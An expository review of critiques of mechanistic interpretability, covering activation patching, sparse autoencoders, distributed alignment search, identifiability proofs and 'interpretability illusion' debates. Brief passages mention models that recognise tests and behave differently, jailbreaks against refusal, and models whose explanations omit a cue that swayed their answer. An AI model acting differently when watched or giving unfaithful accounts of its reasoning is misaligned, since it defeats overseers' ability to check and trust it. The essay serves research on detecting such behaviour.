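# Critiques of Mechanistic Interpretability and the Evidence for Them

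## What mechanistic interpretability claims and what critics object to

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations, and to test the explanation by intervening on them. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training on data. Engineers choose the training procedure but not the computation that results, and the trained weights have no labels explaining what each one does.

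Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two networks can give identical answers on every test question while one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails on the first unusual input. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Output tests can miss these differences, so researchers examine the network's internals in the hope of detecting them.

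Critics of mechanistic interpretability, many of whom work in the field, make three objections. They argue that its explanations can be convincing without being right, that its findings often fail to carry over to new inputs and real models, and that researchers choose questions that are easy to study with the available tools and models. Judging these objections requires knowing what the field promises. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it examines something between input and output and supports a causal claim with an intervention. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace the field's ambition to the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. This standard is demanding because anyone who claims to have explained a behaviour must know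 which parts matter and how they produce it together.

### The parts and the tools

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Each layer uses the lists to compute updates and adds them to the lists. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, two kinds of component compute these updates. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and blocks of neurons transform the information at a single position. Activations are the numbers the network computes at an internal point while processing a particular input. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation inside a layer.

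A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for one concept. Researchers usually look for it as a direction. Projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction strengthens the concept. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others, since some concepts seem to need curved or many-dimensional shapes. Williams and colleagues note that people use "feature" both for the internal pattern and for the thing outside the network that it corresponds to, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. This double meaning is confusing because researchers can find a pattern without knowing what it stands for.

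A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to researchers, carries out one behaviour. The best-known small example completes repeated sequences. For example, it predicts C after A B C A B. In a two-layer transformer built only from attention heads, a first-layer head writes each token's identity into the next position, so the position holding C also records that B came before it. At the second B, a second-layer head gives most weight to the position with that record of B and copies C into the prediction. These two heads are enough in this small model, and larger models use the same principle in a more complicated arrangement.

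Four tools recur throughout the literature. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Researchers often build this vector by running the model on pairs of texts, one with the behaviour they want and one without, and averaging the differences in activations. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input.

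### One patching experiment

Suppose a model reads "2 * (3 + 5) =" and outputs 16. A researcher suspects that one activation in the middle of the network holds the inner sum, 8. She runs the model on "3 * (2 + 1) =", gets 9, and saves the activation from the same place, which should hold 3 if her hypothesis is correct. Then she runs the first problem again, overwrites the activation with the saved value, and lets the model finish. If she is right, the model multiplies 2 by 3 and outputs 6.

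The 6 is informative because rival hypotheses predict other numbers. If the activation had no role, the output would stay at 16. If it held the finished answer, the output would become 9, and if it held the outer factor, the output would be 3 * (3 + 5) = 24. She can also run the opposite check with the saved value from 3 * (6 + 2). The inner sum there is also 8, so the output should stay at 16 even though the outer factor and both addends are different.

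Even if the patch succeeds, the model may not have added anything yet at that point. If the activation carries the two numbers 2 and 1, and a later layer adds them, the patched output is again 6, and the two hypotheses predict the same result for every problem of this form. She would need a finer intervention to distinguish them. If the numbers sit in separate parts of the activation, replacing only the first should make the model compute 2 * (2 + 5) = 14. The result also does not establish that the model takes the same route for (1 + 2) * (3 + 5), or for a sum written out in words. Finally, researchers often do not know where to look, so they test many layers and positions, and the more places they try, the more likely it is that one of them works by luck.

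### Why single neurons disappointed, and what sparse autoencoders were for

Early studies found individual neurons in image networks that responded to edges, and neurons in language networks that tracked quotation marks or brackets, so neurons looked like the natural unit of explanation. But many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

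The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to many features, is the superposition hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The slight overlap between them does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Each neuron then responds to many features because its axis partly aligns with many feature directions. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

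If superposition is right, the job is to recover the hidden directions. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned list of candidate features. It has two equations:

h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x' = W_D h + b_D

Here x is an activation of the original network. The matrix W_E, the constant b_E and the function f turn x into h, a list with many more entries than x has coordinates. In the simplest version, f sets every negative entry to zero, and b_E shifts the point at which an entry becomes nonzero. The reconstruction x' is the sum of the columns of the matrix W_D, each weighted by the matching entry of h, plus the constant b_D. Each column of W_D is a candidate feature direction, and h records which ones are active and how strongly. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x'‖²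 + λ‖h‖₁, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in h.

The two terms conflict. With λ at zero, the SAE has so many entries that it can nearly copy its input, with many entries active and nothing explained. Raising λ switches entries off and discards information. The effect can be calculated exactly for a single feature. Suppose the activation is one direction at strength *a*, and the SAE has the right column for it, of length one. The loss is (a − h)² + λh, which is smallest at h = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore understates the feature's strength by λ/2, and drops the feature altogether if its strength is below λ/2. Later designs keep only a fixed number of the largest entries, which removes the understatement but still discards some information.

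Sparsity also affects which features the SAE learns. Barez and colleagues describe an entry for words that start with S that stays inactive on the word "short" because a more specific entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Activating only the specific entry incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating both. Anyone who used the general entry to detect words that start with S would miss "short". The penalty also doesn't distinguish one entry at strength 1 from two identical entries at strength ½, because the strengths add up to the same total. A good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the SAE's features are the ones the network uses.

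### Four claims that sound alike

Papers may describe a successful probe, a patching result or a circuit diagram by saying that "the model represents X". That sentence can express at least four different claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads the property from activations on new examples | Later layers may never use it |
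| A part affects the output | Ablating, patching or steering it changes the behaviour | The change may not depend on the property at issue |
| A part belongs to the mechanism | The effect depends on that property and exceeds the effect of matched controls | Other parts may do much of the work |
| The whole mechanism is known | The parts reproduce the behaviour by themselves over its full range, and it fails without them | A different account may fit the same results |

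*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) argues that interpretability papers often describe their findings in language that would require stronger kinds of evidence than they have gathered. It works through the case of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the network could be driving both the activations and the refusal. If she changes the activations and the model starts refusing, she has shown that intervening there matters under the conditions she tested. That doesn't establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Even if she works out which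 change would have stopped a particular jailbreak, the result applies only to that prompt.

The inference from "affects the output" to "belongs to the mechanism" is the easiest to make without noticing. Eftekharizadeh (2026) designed an experiment around this inference in *What Would Falsify It?*. Models answered multiple-choice questions accompanied by a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet when the models explained their answers afterwards, three of the four studied credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases. This left open whether the computation behind the explanations used the cue even when the explanations did not mention it.

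In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that tracked the cue very closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Editing along it shifted the word probabilities in the explanation more than editing along a random direction of matching geometry did. The result would have passed with that control alone, but a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about which option the expert had named, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Most of the effect was therefore unrelated to the cue. The verdict was "not established" rather than "absent", since the model might use the cue in a way the experiment did not test. A fourth model did pass on one measure, although the edits being compared differed in size.

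*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes the same distinction for attention heads. A head can matter to a behaviour, and a probe can read the relevant information from it, but these findings don't show that the head plays the role its discoverers attribute to it. Showing that requires an intervention with a matched control.

Barez and colleagues define two tests for whether a circuit is the whole mechanism behind a behaviour. The circuit is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers overwrite everything outside the circuit with activations from a different input. Small circuits rarely pass both tests, and a typical one accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour. The missing part matters most when a team reports finding nothing. A team that reports "no deception circuit" after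 examining a third of the computation could have missed one in the other two thirds.

Some critics think the fourth claim is unattainable for any large model. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a description of a terabyte of weights that is short enough for a person to grasp may have to leave out too much to be true. It also compares models to people, who struggle to give a faithful account of their own thinking. The argument about size is stronger against explaining an entire model than against explaining one behaviour, which may need only a small part of the weights.

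### Doubts before 2020

Most of these worries were in print before SAEs became popular in interpretability research around 2023 and 2024. In the 2010s, a popular way to explain an image classifier was the saliency map, a heat map showing which pixels most affect the output. If the map highlights a cat's ears, a viewer might conclude that the ears led the network to classify the image as a cat. Researchers later found that many methods gave different maps for two networks with identical outputs, and that some gave nearly the same map after the network's weights were randomised. In one experiment, people who saw the maps predicted a network's answers no better than people who did not, and in another they did only slightly better.

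Language researchers had a similar dispute over whether large attention weights show the reasons for a model's output. These weights determine how much an attention head draws on each token. In 2019 Jain and Wallace reported that the weights correlate only weakly with causal importance, and Wiegreffe and Pinter contested their conclusions the same year.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that these were all symptoms of researchers relying on intuition they had not verified. They said visualizations made this worse, because a striking image makes people feel they understand a network whether or not the image is faithful to it. They made the same complaint about research on single neurons. One standard technique computes the input that activates a neuron most. For a neuron that responds to images of random static, the technique may return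 a plain grey square, which looks nothing like those images. Another group had found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text, but when later researchers ablated it, the network could still label sentiment almost as well as before. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty against neurons that respond selectively to one class of input. The networks still worked largely without such neurons, and some performed better.

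They proposed writing hypotheses that experiments could refute. Their example of a bad hypothesis was "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), which no experiment could refute because "foundation" is too vague. Their improved version specifies an experiment, the expected size of the effect and a rival hypothesis. If single neurons matter, ablating those selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies instead on directions spread over many neurons, removing such a direction should reduce accuracy more than ablating single neurons does.

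The search for features as directions followed the second possibility, as Leavitt and Morcos wanted, but the field's methods changed less. Six years later, Barez and colleagues still list hand-picked examples and missing baselines among the common faults of current work. A baseline is a simpler method or a meaningless control that a result must beat to count.

### What would count for or against each objection

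Critics who say that an explanation can be convincing but wrong are questioning the test it passed. Passing is weak evidence if a wrong explanation would also have passed. The objection is stronger when a method returns results that look just as good for a network with random weights, when two incompatible explanations pass the same test, or when later work overturns a published circuit. It is weaker when an explanation beats a matched control, when it predicts the outcome of an intervention not used to find it, or when a method recovers a mechanism that researchers planted.

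Different explanations of the same network are not always incompatible. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, any more than an animal does. A biologist can describe an animal's organs or its cells, and both descriptions are right. On this view, an account in terms of attention heads and another in terms of features can both be right, and they should be judged by how well they support prediction and control. This is a fair reply to critics who object to every pair of differing explanations, but it does not apply to cases like the arithmetic activation, which at a given point holds either the sum or the two separate numbers. The two accounts of that activation predict different outputs under the finer patch, so at most one of them is correct.

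The objection that findings fail to carry over combines failures with different consequences. An explanation that stops working when someone rewords the prompts was wrong or too narrow about the model it described, while one that fails in a second model may still be entirely right about the first. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines in what respects a claim about one model could be expected to hold in others. Two models might run the same algorithm with different internal encodings, or they might share the encodings too, and Barez and colleagues find better support for the first possibility. Another concern is whether laboratory findings apply in practice. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, describes research on toy models and small parts of larger ones, with no assurance that the results apply to the networks people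 use.

Effects that shrink with new wording, data or models support this objection. The best evidence against it would come from researchers who settle on an explanation and then, without refitting anything, correctly predict behaviour on inputs or models they have not yet examined.

Critics also complain that researchers choose questions to suit the available tools and models. This is harder to test, because it can be true even if every published finding is correct and general. Most circuit-discovery methods trace the production of a single token, while a behaviour such as deception can unfold over many. Evidence on how different SAE designs compare comes mostly from two families of models, Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. The pattern resembles what the researcher Sara Hooker named the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and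 software. Evidence that researchers adopted a method before it had beaten simpler ones would support the complaint, and evidence that they dropped convenient tools after bad results would weaken it. The concentration of research on a few tools and models is weak evidence by itself, because sharing a model lets one group check another's result, and geneticists learned a great deal from all breeding the same species of fly. Critics also have to show that important questions went unstudied because no tool was available.

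## What mathematical proofs say about causal explanations

Whether a wrong explanation can pass a causal test is partly a mathematical question, and since 2023 several groups have studied it with proofs, small constructed networks and exhaustive counts. They focus on identifiability, which a method has if the evidence it allows singles out one explanation. Statisticians likewise call a model identifiable if the data would determine its parameters uniquely.

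Much of this work concerns one test, a general form of the arithmetic patch. A researcher writes down a candidate algorithm with named intermediate values, such as "inner sum", and proposes which part of the activations holds each value. She copies that part from one run into another, makes the matching change in the algorithm, and compares the two answers. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of the swaps she tried on which the answers agree. If she doesn't know which part to swap, she can use distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions in the activations that, when swapped, make the network's answers match the algorithm's.

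### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network so small that they could list its possible circuits. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and it was trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A full explanation has to cover where in the network the computation happens and what the parts compute. Méloux and colleagues tried both finding a circuit first and then interpreting it, as some researchers do, and starting from an algorithm and looking for a place in the network where it fits, as others do.

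In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit as a network of its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted. The error of a circuit S, compared with the full model g on a set of inputs X, is the share of inputs on which they disagree:

error(S) = 1 − (1/|X|) Σ 1[S(x) = g(x)]

Eighty-five circuits had an error of zero. The next step was to interpret the neurons in each one as logic gates, but the choice of gate can depend on the threshold above which a value counts as "true". For example, a neuron that computes a + b takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate if the threshold is 0.5 and an AND gate if it is 1.5.

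Méloux and colleagues therefore accepted an interpretation only if it was consistent, meaning that interpreting a neuron's inputs and then applying the gate gives the same result as running the network and then interpreting the neuron. This excludes some interpretations. Suppose a second neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1), which is AND, and the output is the first neuron minus twice the second. Interpreting the first neuron as OR works, because XOR is "OR but not AND". Interpreting it as AND fails, because both neurons would then be interpreted as 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), although the outputs differ. But far too many interpretations remained. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

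The algorithm-first search had a similar outcome. XOR has 56 distinct formulas of the depth this network could implement. The team tested only two of them by hand and found 159 minimal ways to assign their intermediate values to neurons with a perfect interchange score, including some for each formula.

Méloux and colleagues held the level of description fixed, so the earlier point that a biologist can describe an animal by its organs or by its cells does not explain their results. Redundancy may explain some of them. Suppose a network's output is the average of two halves, one computing "OR but not AND" and the other "a without b, or b without a". If any output above 0.25 counts as 1, each half computes XOR perfectly alone. Both circuits have zero error, and both descriptions are true of the network, because it computes XOR twice. It would be a mistake to call either one *the* mechanism.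 Circuit error tests only whether a circuit is sufficient. A test of necessity would reveal the redundancy, because deleting either half doesn't change the network's answers. Redundancy explains less well the hundreds of readings of a single circuit, which assign different steps to the same neurons.

The ambiguity grew as the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30 percent of the components. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

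It is hard to know what this means for a language model. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least that many. But the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on up to four logic gates at once, presumably because less of the network was unused for any one gate. A language model uses its neurons for an enormous number of tasks. They think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why, which is reasonable, but nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large model to check.

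### A map that does the algorithm's work

Méloux and colleagues looked for an algorithm's variables in groups of neurons. Since features rarely align with neurons, most researchers now transform the activations first. They apply an invertible function φ to an activation, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹ to get back an activation the network can use. In DAS, φ is linear, in effect a rotation. But causal abstraction, the theory behind the test, doesn't require φ to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens when φ need not be linear.

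Their theorem is that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task. For every algorithm A and network N that meet the assumptions, there is a φ such that

N(x, swaps made through φ) = A(x, the same swaps)

for every input x and every swap whose values come from running other inputs. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
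- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds almost surely for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

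The arithmetic example shows how the proof works. There are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so a single number can identify a whole input. The proof uses a φ for which every coordinate of φ(h) does this, and labels one of them "inner sum". On the input "2 * (3 + 5)", that coordinate holds a code for the entire problem, from which the value 8 follows. Swapping in the same coordinate from "3 * (2 + 1)" produces a mixture in which one coordinate identifies the second problem and the others identify the first. No natural run produces this mixture, so φ⁻¹ can send it anywhere. According to the algorithm, the answer should now be 2 × 3 = 6, so φ⁻¹ sends the mixture to an activation that makes the network print 6. The third assumption provides uncountably many such activations and there are only countably many mixtures, so each mixture can have its own and φ remains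 invertible. Repeating the construction layer by layer completes the proof.

In this construction, φ does the multiplication and the network only outputs the result. The same construction would also make the network appear to implement an algorithm that adds the numbers in some absurd order.

Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a φ from data. To test whether one could be learned, they used invertible neural networks of various sizes as φ. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind, with the vectors equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the equality variables were easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third, as an earlier study had reported. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every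 layer. The most complex map scored over 80 percent even on an untrained network. But the maps did not work for every algorithm. One that began by copying the first vector stayed near 50 percent under every map, probably because the maps were still too small.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task in which the model must work out which of two named people receives something. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. For the largest model, an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect scores at every stage of training, although the model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. The score reached 100 percent on untrained models of every size. These experiments go further than the theorem, which does not cover these models because they fail its fifth assumption. A model that cannot do the task is not running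 an algorithm for it, so the score must have come from φ.

Linear maps did much better. Their score rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, as it should. But it sometimes exceeded the model's performance, so a rotation may be able to learn part of the task too.

### A patch through an idle path

A linear map can mislead even when it has only one direction to choose. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how, and a network with three hidden values is enough to follow the argument. Let the input be a number x, and let

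h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = h₂ + h₃

Changing h₁ would not change the output y, so h₁ is disconnected. Changing h₂ would, but h₂ is zero for every input, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

To patch along a direction v of length one, a researcher replaces only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h_patched = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v

She chooses v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and patches from x = 1 into x = 0. The source activation is (1, 0, 1), so v·h_source = 1/√2, and the target activation is all zeros. The patched activation is (1/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5, 0). This moves y from 0 to 0.5, halfway to the source's output, even though h₃, the only value that normally carries x to y, is still 0. The patch transferred the difference between the inputs from h₁, which has no effect on y, to h₂, which does. Patching h₁ or h₂ separately would not have changed y.

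In Makelov and colleagues' own version, the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, and the same patch moves it all the way to 1. Patching h₃ gives the same output, so a researcher who looks only at outputs cannot tell which path the model actually uses and which is idle.

Transformers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, each block has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. If one of them tracks the property of interest, DAS can combine it with a dormant direction. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of a learned direction and patched again along what remained. A direction the model uses should keep most of its effect.

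They tried the check on the same kind of two-name sentence, looking for the direction the model uses to represent which name came first. They ran DAS in a block of neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its updates. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A 100 percent reduction removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it on average.

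| What they patched | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Everything in the residual stream is connected to some later component, so "disconnected" there means not read by the three attention heads that mainly produce the answer. The direction found in the residual stream passes the check easily. The direction found in the block loses most of its effect, and replacing the block's entire activation with the one from the other sentence slightly strengthens the right answer. If the block normally carried the information, replacing its entire activation should have worked at least as well as replacing one direction.

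The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect vanished when the disconnected part of that direction was removed. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to one weight matrix, is approximately equivalent to this kind of patch. This would explain why such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

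### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", mainly on geometric grounds. They describe the toy network with y = 2h₂ + h₃ in rotated coordinates, where the supposedly illusory direction carries x to the output, the direction perpendicular to it carries −x, and h₃ carries x. The output is then x − x + x, so the network copies its input in more than one way, and a patch along the first direction reveals one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. They reply that in a transformer, the rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as a block of neurons and the residual stream that bypasses it. They find it implausible that nearly every such block contains a pair of real signals that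 cancel exactly.

Wu and colleagues also argued that h₃, the direction both sides accept, fails the check. The output 2h₂ + h₃ doesn't change if the activation moves along (0, −1, 2), because the changes in 2h₂ and h₃ cancel. Part of the h₃ direction lies along this line, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched with this shortened vector from x = 5 into x = 1, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 percent of the full increase.

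That figure depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues defined their check as a patch along the line that the remaining part spans, which means rescaling that part to length one. With that correction the output reaches 5 and h₃ passes, but so does the illusory direction. The output of this network depends on a single combination of hidden values, and the remaining part lies along that combination whichever direction one starts from. The check is therefore useless in the toy network, as Wu and colleagues suspected, but their calculation does not show that it rejects good directions. A real block passes on hundreds of numbers, so the remaining parts can differ, and in the table they appear to.

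Wu and colleagues' empirical objections are stronger. The direction in the block of neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, while GPT-2 gets the task right 91.6 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues would read 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything. They also distrust measuring how much of the model's preference disappears, because a shift in probability from 50.5 to 50.25 percent would count as removing about half of it. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components normally contribute to a task, so one that removes half the preference is still important. In the factual-recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and then tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this test can confirm only one algorithm, "return the other input's answer", and that a good fit to it is unsurprising.

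The toy network shows that a perfect patching result can come from a path that natural inputs never use. It doesn't show how often this happens, and a researcher who required a high interchange score would have rejected the block direction in GPT-2 anyway.

### Activations that no input produces

The patch activated the idle path because it created the activation (0.5, 0.5, 0), whereas every natural activation in that network has the form (x, 0, x). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patches routinely leave the natural range. Suppose the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Copying the first coordinate of the activation c + (r, 0) into the activation c + (0, r) gives c + (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that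 if one tries enough pairs, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

They then tested three common methods of altering activations: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and swapping directions found by DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other.

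An unnatural change to an activation is often harmless. If the change adds δ to an activation h, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix W with Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) = Wh and nothing later changes. Whether the change matters also depends on the claim, since the same δ could invalidate a claim about what individual weights contribute without affecting a claim about the layer's output.

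For the harmful case, they built a small network that answers "class A" if any of three units is active. The third unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit outputs zero on all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which flips the answer to A only because it switches on the third unit. Adding it to the other class-B activation also flips the answer, but through a unit that class-A inputs do use. A researcher who counted flips would record two successes, though only one reflects how the network normally works.

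Moving the patched activation to the nearest blend of natural class-A activations removes the false success, but it also removes the genuine one, because the network doesn't classify the midpoint of the two class-A activations as A. Grant and colleagues prefer to penalize patched activations during the search for straying from natural ones with the intended values. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the departure from natural activations without lowering the interchange score. In a synthetic task, directions found with a version of the penalty also transferred better to classes outside the training set. But a smaller departure may still open an idle path, and they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

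### The cost of an exhaustive search

Searching every circuit and keeping the best might avoid these ambiguities, but there are too many to check one by one. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small already allow 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many natural versions of the problem also have no general shortcut. For instance, finding a smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm exists for it unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. Several versions remain hard even when an approximate answer would do, though some more modest questions about circuits do have efficient algorithms. The hardness results again concern the worst case, and a heuristic may do well on the networks that training actually produces, but its user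 usually can't confirm that no better circuit exists.

Examining the parts one at a time takes less work, but there is also a proof against it. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, studied small transformers that learn to match nested brackets. They proved that a single layer's attention pattern can be almost random in a network that still does the task perfectly, because the rest of the network can compensate. Ordinary training also led to very different solutions. Someone who expected a head to attend to the matching bracket, and found that it did not, could wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the rule. This is an argument against inferring a mechanism from one head or one weight matrix, but it has less force against interventions that measure the effect on the whole network.

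### What the replies cost

The simplest answer to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. Their construction then fails, and in their own experiments the linear score roughly followed what the model could do. But a linear method will miss whatever the network stores in another form, and they cite studies that found days of the week arranged on a circle and numbers on a helix. A good linear score is also poor evidence that the representation is linear, since the method tests only linear maps. An older dispute about probes involved the same trade-off, because a complex probe may learn the property on its own and a simple one may miss it. Researchers never settled on the right complexity. Allowing only linear maps also doesn't solve the problems posed by the idle path, which is already linear, or the XOR counts, which needed no φ.

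Another answer is to require the method to succeed on cases it has not seen. This catches some of the worst results. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score collapsed. But the perfect scores on untrained models had also come from held-out sentences, which reused the same names. The new cases must therefore differ in a way that defeats memorisation, and the researcher has to guess what that difference is. A demanding test can also reject an explanation that is correct for a narrower range of inputs. An idle path can generalise too. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the block of neurons had its modest effect on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. The XOR network has only four inputs, so there are no unseen cases to test.

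Méloux and colleagues are open to a third answer, which is to accept several explanations. Physicists can describe the same mechanics with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian equations, which make identical predictions, and they choose whichever is convenient. If the purpose is to predict or control a model, an explanation that does so has succeeded, and Wu and colleagues defend DAS partly on this ground. But a researcher who accepts several explanations can no longer say "this is how the network does it". She also can't assume that deleting the circuit she found will remove the behaviour. In the network that averages two halves, deleting that circuit leaves the behaviour exactly as it was, so anyone who wants to eliminate a behaviour needs to know about every circuit that can produce it.

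Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation, as measured by sparsity, did not narrow the candidates to one. They also ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected merely because it uses one more neuron.

### From the worst case to ordinary practice

These proofs all show that something exists, whether a φ that fits, a direction that misleads, or a network with many circuits. They do not show that a typical published explanation is one of the bad ones. Similarly, infinitely many curves pass through any hundred points, but if the points lie on a straight line, that line usually predicts the next point well. The practical question is whether the methods researchers use tend to find the bad explanations. DAS is a concern because it searches for whatever direction produces the desired output, and an idle path produces it just as well as a real one.

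In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured this by planting idle paths in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. A planted unit in a later layer computes max(0, u·x − b), where x is the activation entering that layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is a threshold slightly above the highest value of u·x on the test prompts. The unit therefore outputs 0 on every test prompt, and the model behaves as before. A patch that pushes later activations beyond their usual range can switch the unit on. Liu and Chen disabled the planted units and repeated the patch to identify exactly which successes depended on them.

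When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the altered models, it readily found the planted paths. For the three kinds of path that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" ran mostly through the planted path. Measuring the distance from a patched activation to its natural neighbours did not expose these successes, because they tended to be slightly closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. A better test was to force each neuron later in the network to stay within the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, and check how much of the decision disappeared. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural later activity during the search cut the share of successes that ran mainly through planted paths from nearly all to under 5 percent.

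Liu and Chen then applied the range check to the same models without any planted paths. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, the figure was about 30 percent in one test on subject–verb agreement. For that test, they kept DAS from using the direction the model really uses. Because the test was set up to find patches that depend on out-of-range neurons, the 30 percent figure doesn't estimate how common such patches are in ordinary research.

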